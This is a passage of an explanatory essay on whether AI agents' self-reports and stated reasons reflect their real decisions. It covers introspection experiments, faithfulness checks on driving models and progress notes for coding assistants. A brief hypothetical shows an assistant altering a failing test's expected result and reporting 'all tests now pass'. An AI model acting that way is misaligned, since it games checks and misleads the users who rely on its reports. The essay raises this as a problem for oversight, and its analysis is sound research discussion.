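Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to explaining a decision. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the "bread" vector to the activations from before that reply, the model answered that the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended on earlier activations as well as on the visible text. The second answer was false, since the model never chose the word, so a self-report can depend on internal states and still be wrong.

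In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 percent of usable responses but named the right concept in only 13.9 percent. About three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but lack reliable access to what it is, so they guess.

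Lederman and Mahowald also found that some of the apparent detections were misleading. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as to report that it had received one itself. Even at a layer without this problem, injections led Qwen to report feeling as if it had hands in 29 percent of trials. It reported injected thoughts more often than that at the same layer, so Lederman and Mahowald still consider the effect real.

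The low success rates may partly reflect how companies train their models to talk about themselves. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found features in Gemma 3 27B that respond to a disturbance by suppressing other features that by default make the model answer "no". When they removed the activation pattern associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Naming the concept depended on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

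### Detection without self-monitoring

Singh and colleagues argue that none of this establishes introspection in a strong sense. For that, they require that the model's report depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone, and that it come from a representation *of* those states. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review also uses its activations, but nobody concludes that it is examining its own representation of sentiment.

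Some experiments fail the first condition. A model can sometimes correctly report its own *sampling temperature*, the setting that controls how random its text is. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) presents evidence that the report follows the style of the text. A model that has written a "crazy" sentence on request generally reports a high temperature, whatever the actual setting. In other studies, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict these labels equally well from the words of the input alone.

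Concept injection meets the first condition because the text stays the same. To test what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these as injections too. When the researchers offered prompt manipulation as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. The models seem to report that something is odd, whether it comes from the prompt or from their activations.

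In an easier task, researchers disturb the activations for one of nine sentences and ask the model which one. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6 percent of the time at the most favourable layer, where guessing would give 11.1 percent. But a simple classifier trained on the model's activations reached 99.1 percent, and it reached 37.2 percent even when the network still had its random starting weights. The disturbance is easy to detect in the activations, so a model can locate it without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

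Singh and colleagues' three-way test separates sensitivity to interventions from sensitivity to anything odd, but a model could pass it without monitoring itself. In their example, a rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. This rule could detect injections reliably without representing the model's state as its own. A stronger experiment would look for a separate monitoring component and disable it. If the model monitors itself, its reports should fail while its performance on the underlying task stays the same. If the reports come directly from the representations used for the task, it should be hard to damage reporting and task performance separately. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) takes a step toward this experiment by identifying components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and which position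 it reports.

Someone building an explanation system can set much of this dispute aside. The important question for an explanation is whether the cause of the decision also shapes the report, and this might happen without the model monitoring itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore looks for computation that the decision and the self-report share. Guo and colleagues provide evidence of this kind by swapping activations, but only for questions about hints.

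### Using self-reports in practice

If a model has had no special training, its answer to "Why did you do that?" is best treated as a rationale, like the *Frogger* comments. The answer is least reliable when the decision was caused by a bias, a fault or an unusual strategy, which is when an operator most needs an explanation.

An agent's denial that anything unusual is affecting it is also weak evidence against a hidden influence. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and that researchers could detect in its activations at the point where it formed its answer. Questions about the state produced at most 2.2 percentage points more reports than matched controls did, although the model could learn to name the state without error.

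A builder can expect more from narrow questions with measurable answers. Suppose a language model controlled the engineer in the search-and-rescue task. The builder could ask whether the engineer would still go east if room (2, 2) had no rubble, then remove the rubble and run the model again to find out. Repeating this in many situations would produce training examples like those of Li and colleagues, and the builder could set some aside for testing. Once trained on the rest, the engineer could answer such questions during use without waiting for a simulation.

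Such training reached 83.4 percent accuracy on hints, but with a small model, one type of question and test cases similar to the training data. A builder would need to test each new type of question separately and repeat the tests after major updates. Li and colleagues advise checking self-reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

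## Making the agent state its reasons before it acts

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts can influence the action, unlike a self-report it gives afterwards. Much of the work on this design concerns cars. A *driving model* takes camera images and the car's recent motion, and produces both text and a path for the next few seconds. Some driving models first write a reasoning trace, for example that construction barriers block part of the lane and the car should move right, and then compute the path with that text in their context. Robotics researchers use the same design and call it *embodied chain of thought*, and NVIDIA (2026) has applied its Alpamayo driving models to robot navigation.

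### Why the path need not depend on the reason

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the policy of such a model as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o),

where o is the observation, z is the reasoning and a is the action, here a path. The model produces a reason with probability π(z | o) and then a path with probability π(a | z, o). Because o appears in π(a | z, o) next to z, the path can depend directly on the camera images.

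Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane. The table gives invented probabilities that two models change lanes after each of two reasons, with the same images each time.

| Reason in the model's context | Model A changes lanes | Model B changes lanes |
|---|---|---|
| A tree blocks the lane, so change lanes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The lane is clear, so keep going | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Model A uses the reason to choose the path, while model B works out the path from the images without using the reason. A passenger can't tell them apart if both normally write the correct reason. The equation holds for both models because any joint probability can be factored this way, so it can't show whether the text affects the path.

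Ordinary training does not favour model A. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, prove this for planners that learn by imitating an expert driver. Each recorded scene x comes with one expert path, and therefore with one correct decision c\*(x), such as slowing down. Take any planner P(x, c) that turns a scene and a stated decision into a path, and define a second planner

P′(x, c) = P(x, c\*(x)).

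P′ ignores the decision it receives and uses the expert's decision for that scene. The two decisions are always the same in the training data, so P and P′ have the same training error. Real planners can come close to P′ whenever the images are enough to infer the expert's decision, which is usually what makes a scene useful for training.

### How Alpamayo-R1 works

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, describes a model that later studies often use for comparison. A vision-language model processes two seconds of images and motion and writes a reason, often two or three sentences long. A smaller network, the action module, then receives the vision-language model's internal representations of the images, the motion and the reason. The action module refines random noise in a few steps into accelerations and steering for about the next six seconds. It therefore has the full access to the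 images that π(a | z, o) allows.

The reasons in the training data had to meet stricter rules than in earlier driving datasets. According to the paper, earlier explanations were often vague ("be cautious"), mentioned irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, or cited events that happened after the driver acted. For the new dataset of 700,000 video segments, labellers listed possible causes using only the two seconds before a decision. They then watched what the car did, chose at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a fixed list, and wrote a reason that linked the decisions to the causes. Vision-language models such as GPT-5 did most of this labelling.

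These rules keep hindsight out of the list of causes. But the reasons, like those in BDD-X, are an observer's interpretation of a human driver's actions, and they contain no information about how the model computes its own path.

After this imitation stage, reinforcement learning adds three rewards:

- *Reasoning:* another model scores the reason from 0 to 5 for how well it matches the reference.
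- *Agreement:* software reduces the path to simple manoeuvres, such as slowing or steering left, and compares them with the behaviour described in the reason. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise.
- *Path quality:* the path should be smooth, close to the human driver's and free of collisions.

The table shows how the rewards affected a version with half a billion parameters. Path error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

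| Rewards | Reason score | Agreement | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reasoning, agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, agreement, safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding the reasoning alone produced reasons that scored much better but matched the path less often, so a builder who graded only the text would have seen an improvement. The agreement reward fixed the mismatch, but it doesn't test whether a different reason would have led to a different path. Model B could earn the full reward by computing the path from the images and writing a reason that fits.

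*Alpamayo-R1* also reports that its model drives better than the same model trained to produce only paths. On challenging scenes, the best of six predicted paths was off by 0.868 metres on average, compared with 0.994 for the path-only model. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the road 11 percent of the time instead of 17. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 percent, well within the margin of error. These gains do not show that the path follows the stated reason, because learning to write reasons may have improved the network's representation of the road, which the action module would use regardless of the stated reason.

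A policy can also do well in this simulator without a large language model. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters that outperformed the released Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways.

The successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, combines a 32-billion-parameter reasoner with a 2-billion-parameter action module. According to NVIDIA, the action module works from the reasoner's internal representation, so information from the images can still affect the path without passing through the text. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* adds that the model outputs named manoeuvres such as yield, lane change and stop, which are easier for software to compare with a path than a sentence is.

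### Better driving without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from *functional* reasoning, which improves the driving. To see whether the two improve together, they used 200 driving scenes to compare Alpamayo 1.5 before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions gave substantially different reasons and whether each reason fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

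Sideways error fell most reliably in scenes where the later version also gave the better reason. But it often fell when neither reason fitted the scene, and even when the earlier version's reason was better. Error along the direction of travel fell about equally whether both reasons fitted the scene or neither did. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which seems right for 200 scenes divided into several groups. Still, the result shows that a builder cannot take better driving as evidence of better reasons. Whether either version used its reasons is a separate question that this comparison cannot settle, since a path can depend on a bad reason too.

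### Five consistency checks

Foutter and colleagues then trained a model of their own to write its reasoning in three parts: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification for the move (z₂), and a named manoeuvre for speed and steering (z₃). In the ideal case each part depends only on the one before it:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃).

Here the path depends on the images only through the words. Foutter and colleagues call such a policy *mechanistically faithful*. One could test this by changing "lane keeping" to "turn right" in the text. The car should then plan a right turn, even if the images show a straight road.

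Such interventions are impractical to run throughout training, so Foutter and colleagues use a weaker standard, *behavioural faithfulness*, which requires only the finished text and path. It consists of five yes-or-no checks. With the fallen tree, they work as follows:

- *Image and scene:* the description should mention the tree.
- *Scene and justification:* if the description says that the tree blocks the lane, the justification should not rely on a clear lane.
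- *Justification and manoeuvre:* a justification for going around the tree should lead to a lane change or something similar.
- *Manoeuvre and path:* if the named manoeuvre is a lane change, the path should enter the other lane.
- *Justification and path:* if the justification says that the car will slow down, the path should slow down, whatever the manoeuvre's name.

To apply the checks at scale, the researchers trained Pinocchio, a 4-billion-parameter critic model. They collected 40,000 examples, including ordinary model output and reasoning with planted contradictions, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge each one on all five checks. On a sample of 100, Gemini's judgements matched the majority of four human annotators 87 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the check. Pinocchio was then trained to reproduce Gemini's judgements, and did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.87.

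The critic gives each pair (u, v) a probability c(u, v) of being consistent. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, the driving model's reward is

r = −(path error) + Σ λ log c(u, v),

where the sum covers the five pairs and λ sets the weight of each. A pair that the critic considers 99 percent likely to be consistent costs about 0.01, and one that it considers 10 percent likely costs about 2.3. The model therefore learns which step went wrong, whereas the agreement reward in *Alpamayo-R1* compares only the reason as a whole with the path.

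The table compares this reward with two others on about 20,000 scenes in Germany, after training in the United States. The judge in the middle column rewards reasons that match the expert's, much as *Alpamayo-R1* does. All figures except path error are percentages of cases that passed.

| Measure | Path reward only | Judge of reasons | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene | 51.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
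| Scene and justification | 72.7 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Manoeuvre and path | 73.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Justification and path | 59.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| All checks together | 43.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |
| Path error | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.32 |

The paper's headline gains in faithfulness, 4 and 18 percent, are percentage-point differences in the row for all checks together. They come from closer agreement between words and path, since Pinocchio was worse than the judge of reasons at describing the scene. On American scenes, it led that judge by only 2.4 points. Gemini labelled the critic's training data and also graded the results, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's particular standards. Pinocchio's path error was only about 4 percent larger than that of the model trained only on paths.

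Foutter and colleagues also used Gemini to edit hazards such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model responded appropriately in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6 percent of them (about five scenes), compared with 4.6 percent (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. They report this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of about two scenes could easily be chance.

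Scored separately by Gemini, the Pinocchio-trained model's path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes (31.8 percent), but its reasoning did so in only 12 (18.2 percent). In at least nine scenes, then, Gemini scored the path as responding to a hazard and the reasoning as not responding. Some of those cars may have been slowing down anyway. Otherwise, the mismatch is consistent with the images affecting the path without going through the words.

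### Why passing every check is not enough

Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful policy passes every check if the judge is perfect. In such a policy, the scene description leads to the justification, the justification to the manoeuvre and the manoeuvre to the path, so each should fit what came before it. If a policy fails a check by a perfect judge, at least one of these steps did not lead to the next.

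The converse is false, as model B shows. One part of its network could recognize the tree and plan a lane change, while another part recognizes the tree and writes a correct explanation of why a lane change makes sense. Replacing the text with "the lane is clear" would leave the path unchanged, because the text never influenced it. Yet the model would pass every check in every scene and get the highest possible Pinocchio score. Training with Pinocchio as the reward could produce such a model.

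Finding model B requires changing the words while keeping the images fixed, as *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) does. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that contradictory reasons barely changed the paths of current driving models.

The claim that passing is necessary also needs a qualification, because the proof assumes that each step makes sense given the one before. Suppose a car mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, writes that a pedestrian is crossing, and brakes for that reason. Its explanation correctly gives the reason it braked, but fails the check of whether the described scene matches the image, because there was no pedestrian. That check helps catch errors of perception, but an accident investigator would want the car to report the pedestrian it mistakenly detected.

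The ideal chain is also too strict for a working car. A label such as "turn right" doesn't indicate where the kerb is, so the planner needs the images to steer. A builder has to choose which features of the path the words should control.

### Making the stated decision a commitment

One way to strengthen the link is to train on reasons that actually produced the path. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) take these reasons from rule-based planners, which rule out unsafe manoeuvres, score the rest and select one. Software records these steps in a simulator and turns them into text, and a 4-billion-parameter model learns to write the text and then the path. Measured against the planner's path, the model's average error over three seconds was 0.26, compared with 0.47 for the same model trained without reasons. The training text is faithful to the planner's reasoning, but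 the model could still learn to produce the text and the path each directly from the images, as model B does.

Commit2Drive trains the model to state a speed decision before it plans a path. The decision is to stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate, and it comes with a target, such as a distance for a stop or a speed of 4 metres per second for slowing down. A fixed rule can classify any path as one of these decisions. A path that ends below 0.5 metres per second counts as a stop. Otherwise, a change in speed of more than 1 metre per second counts as slowing down or accelerating, and anything less counts as keeping speed.

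The planner receives the decision as a code for a particular kind of motion. So that the planner has to use the code, Zhang, Shum and Breckon add examples of what the expert did not do. They keep the shape of the expert's path, recalculate its timing for each of the other decisions, and discard versions that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. That leaves an average of 2.67 acceptable decisions per scene. The planner P′ now fails because the same images have several correct paths, and only the stated decision determines which one to produce.

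The table compares Commit2Drive with MindDrive, the earlier driving model it builds on. The driving scores come from 220 simulated routes. The figures in brackets were published for MindDrive, and the others are from Zhang, Shum and Breckon's own runs.

| Measure | MindDrive | Commit2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Decision differs from planned path | 83.5% | 1.8% |
| Path follows a decision forced on the model | 27–30% | at least 99% |
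| Decision differs from executed motion | 69.6% | 52.4% |
| Driving score | 73.24 (78.04) | 78.50 |
| Successful routes | 46.59% (55.09%) | 55.91% |

The forced decisions are the most important evidence here because mechanistic faithfulness requires this kind of intervention. They show that the stated decision controls the planned speed. Much of this control comes from the extra examples. Without them, the path followed every forced decision in only 32.4 percent of scenes.

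Commit2Drive's better control did not measurably worsen its driving. Its driving score is more than 5 points higher than MindDrive's in the researchers' own run, but less than half a point higher than MindDrive's published score, so it is safest to assume a small gain or none. Another model, SimLingo, was trained on different data and scored 85.07, but its commentary conflicted with its planned speed in 49.3 percent of frames.

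In 52.4 percent of frames, the car's motion over the next 2.5 seconds did not match the decision it had just stated, a mismatch that a passenger would notice. The model makes a new plan at every step, so it may plan to slow down, state this correctly, and replace the plan a moment later. SimLingo's mismatch rate was 21.0 percent, so its commentary is more reliable for predicting what the car will do, though it describes the current plan less accurately.

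The commitment also covers only what the car will do about its speed, such as "slow down to 4 metres per second", and not why. A red light is one reason that does have a guaranteed effect, because when the model's perception reports one for its lane, software removes keeping speed and accelerating from the options. For most other decisions, the commitment would be the same whether the model slowed down because of a pedestrian or because of something that usually appears near pedestrians.

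### How much freedom the action keeps

The designs differ in how far the path can depart from the words.

| Design | What links the path to the words | What the path can still do |
|---|---|---|
| *Alpamayo-R1* | A reward when the reason and path describe the same behaviour | Follow the images and disregard the reason |
| Pinocchio | A reward for consistency at five points | The same, as long as the text remains consistent |
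| *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* | Training text from the planner that chose the path | Follow the images, with no penalty for contradicting the text |
| *Commit2Drive* | Training on several decisions for the same scene | Steer freely, and depart from the speed decision in rare cases |

Giving a model less freedom to depart from its stated decision is not always better, because mistakes in the decision then become driving mistakes. When MindDrive's decision and path conflicted in recorded scenes, the decision was wrong 71 percent of the time and the path 13 percent. Forcing that model to follow its stated decisions would have made it drive worse. Commit2Drive can use a tighter link partly because its training also corrects the stated decisions, using labels taken from the expert's actual motion.

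Even in Commit2Drive, the link between the words and the path is learned, so the two can still disagree. The rule for inferring a decision from a path could be used to catch disagreements while the car is driving, although Zhang, Shum and Breckon did not use it that way. Anyone adding such a check would need to decide what the car should do when the two disagree, and MindDrive's record suggests that it should not always trust the words.

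## Timing the explanation and answering follow-up questions

Even an accurate explanation of a car's plan helps a passenger only if it arrives while it still applies. Software can write a sentence in a fraction of a second, but a person needs several seconds to hear or read it, and the car may make dozens of decisions in that time.

### A delay budget for fifteen words

A 15-word reason such as "I am moving left because a fallen tree is blocking the lane ahead of us" is roughly 20 tokens. *Alpamayo-R1* reports 99 milliseconds per decision on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a high-end graphics processor. Writing 40 tokens of reasoning takes 70 of those milliseconds, and a decision without reasoning takes 29. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, measured the released model on a DGX Spark, a compact computer for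 AI work. A decision took about 4 seconds on that machine, and the model wrote 10.12 tokens per second. This is not a controlled comparison, because the hardware and software differ and the model sizes may too.

The table assumes round figures of 150 words a minute for speech and 240 for reading. It also assumes that the car makes ten decisions a second, the rate at which Alpamayo's cameras supply images.

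| Step | Time for 15 words | Decisions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, at the *Alpamayo-R1* speed | 0.035 s | Less than 1 |
| Writing, on the DGX Spark | 2.0 s | 20 |
| Reading | 3.75 s | 37 |
| Speaking | 6.0 s | 60 |

Speaking the sentence takes six seconds, about 170 times as long as writing it on the faster machine. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 83 metres in that time. Alpamayo 1 plans 6.4 seconds ahead, so speaking the sentence takes nearly as long as driving the planned path.

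A spoken reason therefore has to describe something that stays true over many decisions, such as a lane change, rather than the latest steering adjustment. This is hard because the car may change its plan before the sentence ends. Commit2Drive's car often departed from its stated speed decision within 2.5 seconds, while a 15-word sentence takes more than five seconds to say.

The budget is tighter still if the passenger is supposed to be able to stop the manoeuvre. That requires

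t(write) + t(deliver) + t(respond) < t(action),

where t(action) is the time left before the action becomes irreversible. With 0.035 seconds to write, 6 to speak and an assumed 1.5 to respond, the car would have to speak more than 7.5 seconds ahead, which is beyond the end of its planned path. A faster model can't fix this, but a shorter message can. "Tree ahead, moving left" takes 1.6 seconds to say.

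Slower agents have more time to explain each decision. A search-and-rescue robot that picks a new room every ten seconds could give a full sentence of explanation before each move and still leave its operator a couple of seconds to object.

### What a builder can prepare in advance

On the DGX Spark, writing the reason accounted for at most about half of the delay. Alpamayo 1 usually writes 11 to 20 tokens, which takes 1.1 to 2 seconds at about 10 tokens per second. Processing the images and prompt and computing the path take up most of the remaining time.

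Some of this work is the same every time. Jeon and colleagues reserved the memory for the path computation in advance and recorded its sequence of processor instructions for replay, which cut that step from 0.65 to 0.47 seconds. A builder could also process the fixed part of the prompt once and reuse the result. This wouldn't work with Alpamayo 1 as it stands, because it receives the images before its instructions, and in a model of this type each token's representation depends on the tokens before it. The builder would have to put the fixed text first and train the model with that order.

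Alpamayo 1 normally writes a separate reason for each path it proposes. Jeon and colleagues saved the most time by having it write one reason and compute six paths from it. Together with their other changes, this reduced the delay from 13.33 to 4.10 seconds. The best of the six paths was still about as close to the human driver's path, with an error of 0.743 compared with 0.725 before. In simulation, the car went slightly further before its first failure, 137 metres compared with 132.

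That is good for speed but less good for explanation. If different reasons led to different paths, sharing one reason should have made the six paths more alike, but Jeon and colleagues saw little sign of this. The path may depend only weakly on the words of the reason. They also mention the possibility that the separate reasons largely repeated each other, so that sharing one lost very little. Their experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

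They also point out that a slow model can run alongside a small, fast one that does the moment-to-moment driving. This removes the time pressure on generating the text, but if the fast model chose the action, the slow model's reason is at best a reason for agreeing with that choice.

Builders can record explanations in advance instead of generating them, but the system must still choose the right one to play. The recording "Stopping for a pedestrian" is correct only if the car is stopping because of the pedestrian. To check this, the system has to run the policy again with the pedestrian removed. It could start the check on detecting the pedestrian, before the car brakes.

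### Before or after, what or why

Koo and colleagues (2015) tested messages in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Some drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. Drivers preferred the reason alone, and those who heard only the action drove worst. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. Du and colleagues (2019) varied the timing of explanations for 32 people in a simulated automated car. Participants trusted the car more, and preferred it more strongly, when explanations came before it acted than when they came afterwards. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ.

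Both results make sense for somebody who is watching the road and may need to take over. A passenger in a fully automated car has less use for the information and may be busy with something else, so the system may not need to explain every event.

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested this with 41 people who rode in a simulated automated car, using a virtual-reality headset. Under one policy, the car announced every event immediately. Under the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing. The researchers fixed both policies in advance. When the car spoke about an event under both policies, it used the same wording and voice. Participants rated the communication after each event on scales from 1 to 7. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for announcing everything and the second is for the selective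 policy.

| Event and passenger's activity | Selective policy | Appropriateness | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, watching the road | Silent | 4.66 → 4.46 | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Work zone, watching the road | Silent | 4.37 → 4.61 | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle, phone task with breaks | Immediate | 6.05 → 6.07 | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
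| Later arrival time, phone task with breaks | Delayed | 4.17 → 5.20 | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point, watching a video | Delayed | 4.05 → 5.00 | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown, watching a video | Silent | 3.68 → 5.20 | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |

Some of these differences are almost inevitable, since a silent car can't interrupt anyone or tell them anything useful. The results for delayed messages are more informative. Waiting made the messages seem more appropriate and less disruptive, with no significant loss of usefulness. News of a later arrival time can wait because it is just as useful after 20 seconds, but news of an approaching ambulance would not be.

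Both policies did the same thing for the emergency vehicle, so it provides a rough check on the ratings. Participants still rated the selective policy as more of an interruption, by about half a point. Perhaps an announcement stands out more in a quieter car. Either way, differences of that size elsewhere in the table deserve caution.

Average trust was nearly the same under both policies (4.95 and 4.96), but the more people had trusted automated cars beforehand, the more they favoured the selective policy, with a correlation of 0.79 for appropriateness. Some participants used the announcements as evidence of what the car had detected. One said that hearing about the emergency vehicle "confirms that the car noticed the event too". When the car stays silent, passengers lose that evidence, even if they can see the pedestrian themselves. A short acknowledgement or an icon on a screen might restore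 it while demanding less attention than a sentence, though Hamid and colleagues did not test either.

All the participants were between 19 and 30. Each combination of activity and priority contained only one kind of event, so the results may depend on the events chosen. The messages were always correct because the researchers had scripted the events. A real car that announces only some events could also stay silent because it failed to detect one, and the passenger would not know why it was silent.

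### Progress notes during long tasks

A language model that writes software or researches a question may work for minutes or hours, so the time it takes to write an explanation hardly matters. But the user cannot read everything the model writes. A 3,000-word reasoning trace takes more than twelve minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and a long task can produce many traces.

Assistants therefore show shorter text while they work. Common forms are a checklist of steps, a line before each use of a tool ("Running the tests") and a summary of the reasoning so far. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it showed users a model-written summary of the reasoning and hid the full reasoning trace. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025, also returned summaries of their reasoning, written by a separate model.

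A 60-word summary of that 3,000-word trace is 2 percent of its length. It will probably leave out the options the assistant rejected, its doubts, and details that seemed minor when the summary was written. Suppose an assistant can't find out why a test fails, so it changes the test's expected result. Its progress note might say "Updated the test; all tests now pass". That is true, but the user would also want to know that the assistant changed the expected result without finding the cause of the failure.

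The trace may also be incomplete, as the explanations in Eftekharizadeh's experiments were, and a summarizer can't restore a cause that the trace omits. The real reason can therefore be lost between the computation and the trace, or between the trace and the summary. The second loss is easier to measure because anyone with access to the trace can compare it with the summary.

Notes about actions are easier to verify than notes about reasons. Software can check "Running the tests" against a log of the commands the assistant ran, and can list every changed file whether or not the assistant mentions it. It seems sensible for builders to generate the record of actions from the log and use the model's own words only for the reasons, labelled as such. The timing rule from the car applies here. A note about deleting a database is useful if it appears before the deletion and the assistant then pauses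 long enough for the user to read it and object.

*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a related problem in an assistant that recommends a holiday destination. When the user asks why, the assistant answers that the user had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. The answer fits the conversation, but the user cannot tell whether those remarks shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant found them afterwards. A follow-up question won't settle this if the reply comes from the same source, so the system has to do something other than write more text.

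### Turning a question into an operation

A user may ask, "Would you have moved left without the tree?", and the answer may not appear in anything the system has written. To answer properly, the system must work out what the user is asking, choose an operation that would provide the answer, run it on the model and put the result into words.

TalkToModel (Slack and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It translated a typed question into a command in a small formal language, ran the command on a predictive model and inserted the result into a template. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, estimated that understanding free text in a similar way would mean processing around 40,000 phrases for a new dataset, and had their users pick questions from a menu instead. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI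 All You Need?*, also built a menu-based system, for a model that uses eleven facts, or *features*, to predict whether a loan applicant is creditworthy. The table combines the main questions from the two menu-based systems.

| Question | Operation on the model |
|---|---|
| Which features mattered most here? | Estimate how much each feature pushed this prediction up or down (SHAP or LIME) |
| What is the smallest change that would switch the prediction? | Search for a similar case with a different prediction (MACE or DiCE) |
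| What could change without switching it? | Search for conditions that keep the prediction the same (Anchors) |
| What if this value were different? | Change the value and run the model again |
| How does this feature matter in general? | Vary it across many cases and average the predictions (partial dependence) |

The answers differ in how directly they reflect the model. Rerunning the model with a different income gives exactly what it would predict for that applicant. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for slightly altered versions of the case, so its ranking of features is approximate and may misrepresent the original model.

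A language model now makes the translation much easier. In a second version of the loan system, He and colleagues gave GPT-4 the explanation methods as tools. Users typed whatever they liked, GPT-4 chose a method, the software ran it, and GPT-4 wrote the answer. No one had to collect thousands of phrases, but each loan decision took an average of 13 calls to the language model. Calls that depend on each other add delay because they must run in sequence.

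A language model can answer a what-if question without running anything, so the middle step is easy to leave out. In the chat system of Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 answers follow-up questions from the agent's decision path, which is included in its prompt. Its answer about an engineer in a room without rubble is therefore a prediction from that path, not the result of a run. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar exchange with Video-LLaMA2 about four driving scenes. After the model explained a scene, the researchers tested its earlier answers with causal, contrastive and counterfactual questions. This test can expose contradictions, but it can't show that a consistent explanation is correct.

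Unlike a loan system, an agent that acts in real time may have made many more decisions by the time someone asks about one. Suppose a passenger asks "Why did we move over?" five seconds after the car moved. At ten decisions a second, the car has made 50 more since then, and its cameras now show a clear road. The system must find the decision the passenger means and retrieve what the car observed then, or it will explain the wrong moment. It therefore needs a running record of observations, decisions and the version of the policy in use. A menu is not much help in finding the right decision, but a language model can match "move over" to a logged lane change.

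A correct result can still be worded inaccurately. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) had 20 people compare original template answers with new ones from a GPT-4 model for 20 questions from real dialogues about loans and diabetes risk. The prompt included the explanation method's result and an instruction not to add anything. Raters found the new answers more coherent, plausible and useful. AI experts rated them less factually correct than the templates, while lay raters rated them more correct.

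Lay people may mistake fluency for accuracy, but these ratings are a weak basis for any conclusion about how accurate the answers were, because the raters hardly agreed with one another about accuracy, even within each group. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.018 among the experts and 0.036 among the most consistent lay raters. A builder would do better to have software compare the numbers and feature names in each answer with the result that went into the prompt.

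### Whether conversation improves understanding

The most favourable evidence comes from conversations with people. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) showed 120 participants explanations of image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. The explanations used either LIME or a heat-map method called Grad-CAM to highlight the parts of the picture that had influenced the classifier. For each of five pictures, three classifiers gave the same answer, and participants had to use the highlighting to pick the one that would be most accurate on new pictures. Half of the participants then chatted for about 15 minutes with a human expert they believed was an AI system. The others had 15 minutes to study the explanations on their own. Everyone then repeated the test.

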